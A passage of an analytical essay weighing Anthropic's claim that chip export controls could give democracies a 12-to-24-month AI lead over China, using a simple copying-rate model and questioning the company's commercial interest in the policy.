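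Some people want a lead to last longer. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI. Amodei wants to limit chip exports to China to help create that lead.

The gap between American and Chinese models would have to grow to roughly two or three times its recent average of seven months. In the illustration with *s* at 2, a calendar lead of 12 months requires *c* to fall to about 0.04, and 24 months requires 0.02. Blocking distillation and theft would lower *c*. A chip shortage would also slow Chinese developers' own work, so copying might not have to fall as far. Neither blocking copying nor restricting chips would prevent independent discovery, and chip controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

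Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy, because its Chinese competitors sell similar models for less and it would gain customers if they fell behind. It may still be right about the danger of an authoritarian state developing superhuman AI first. But outsiders should want evidence for the 12-to-24-month lead from someone who doesn't compete with DeepSeek.

A national lead wouldn't give any one company a monopoly, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all share it. It would give them time to slow down together if they could agree to. Otherwise, each would still be racing against two American companies a few weeks behind, and China would have another year to decide whether to sabotage all three.
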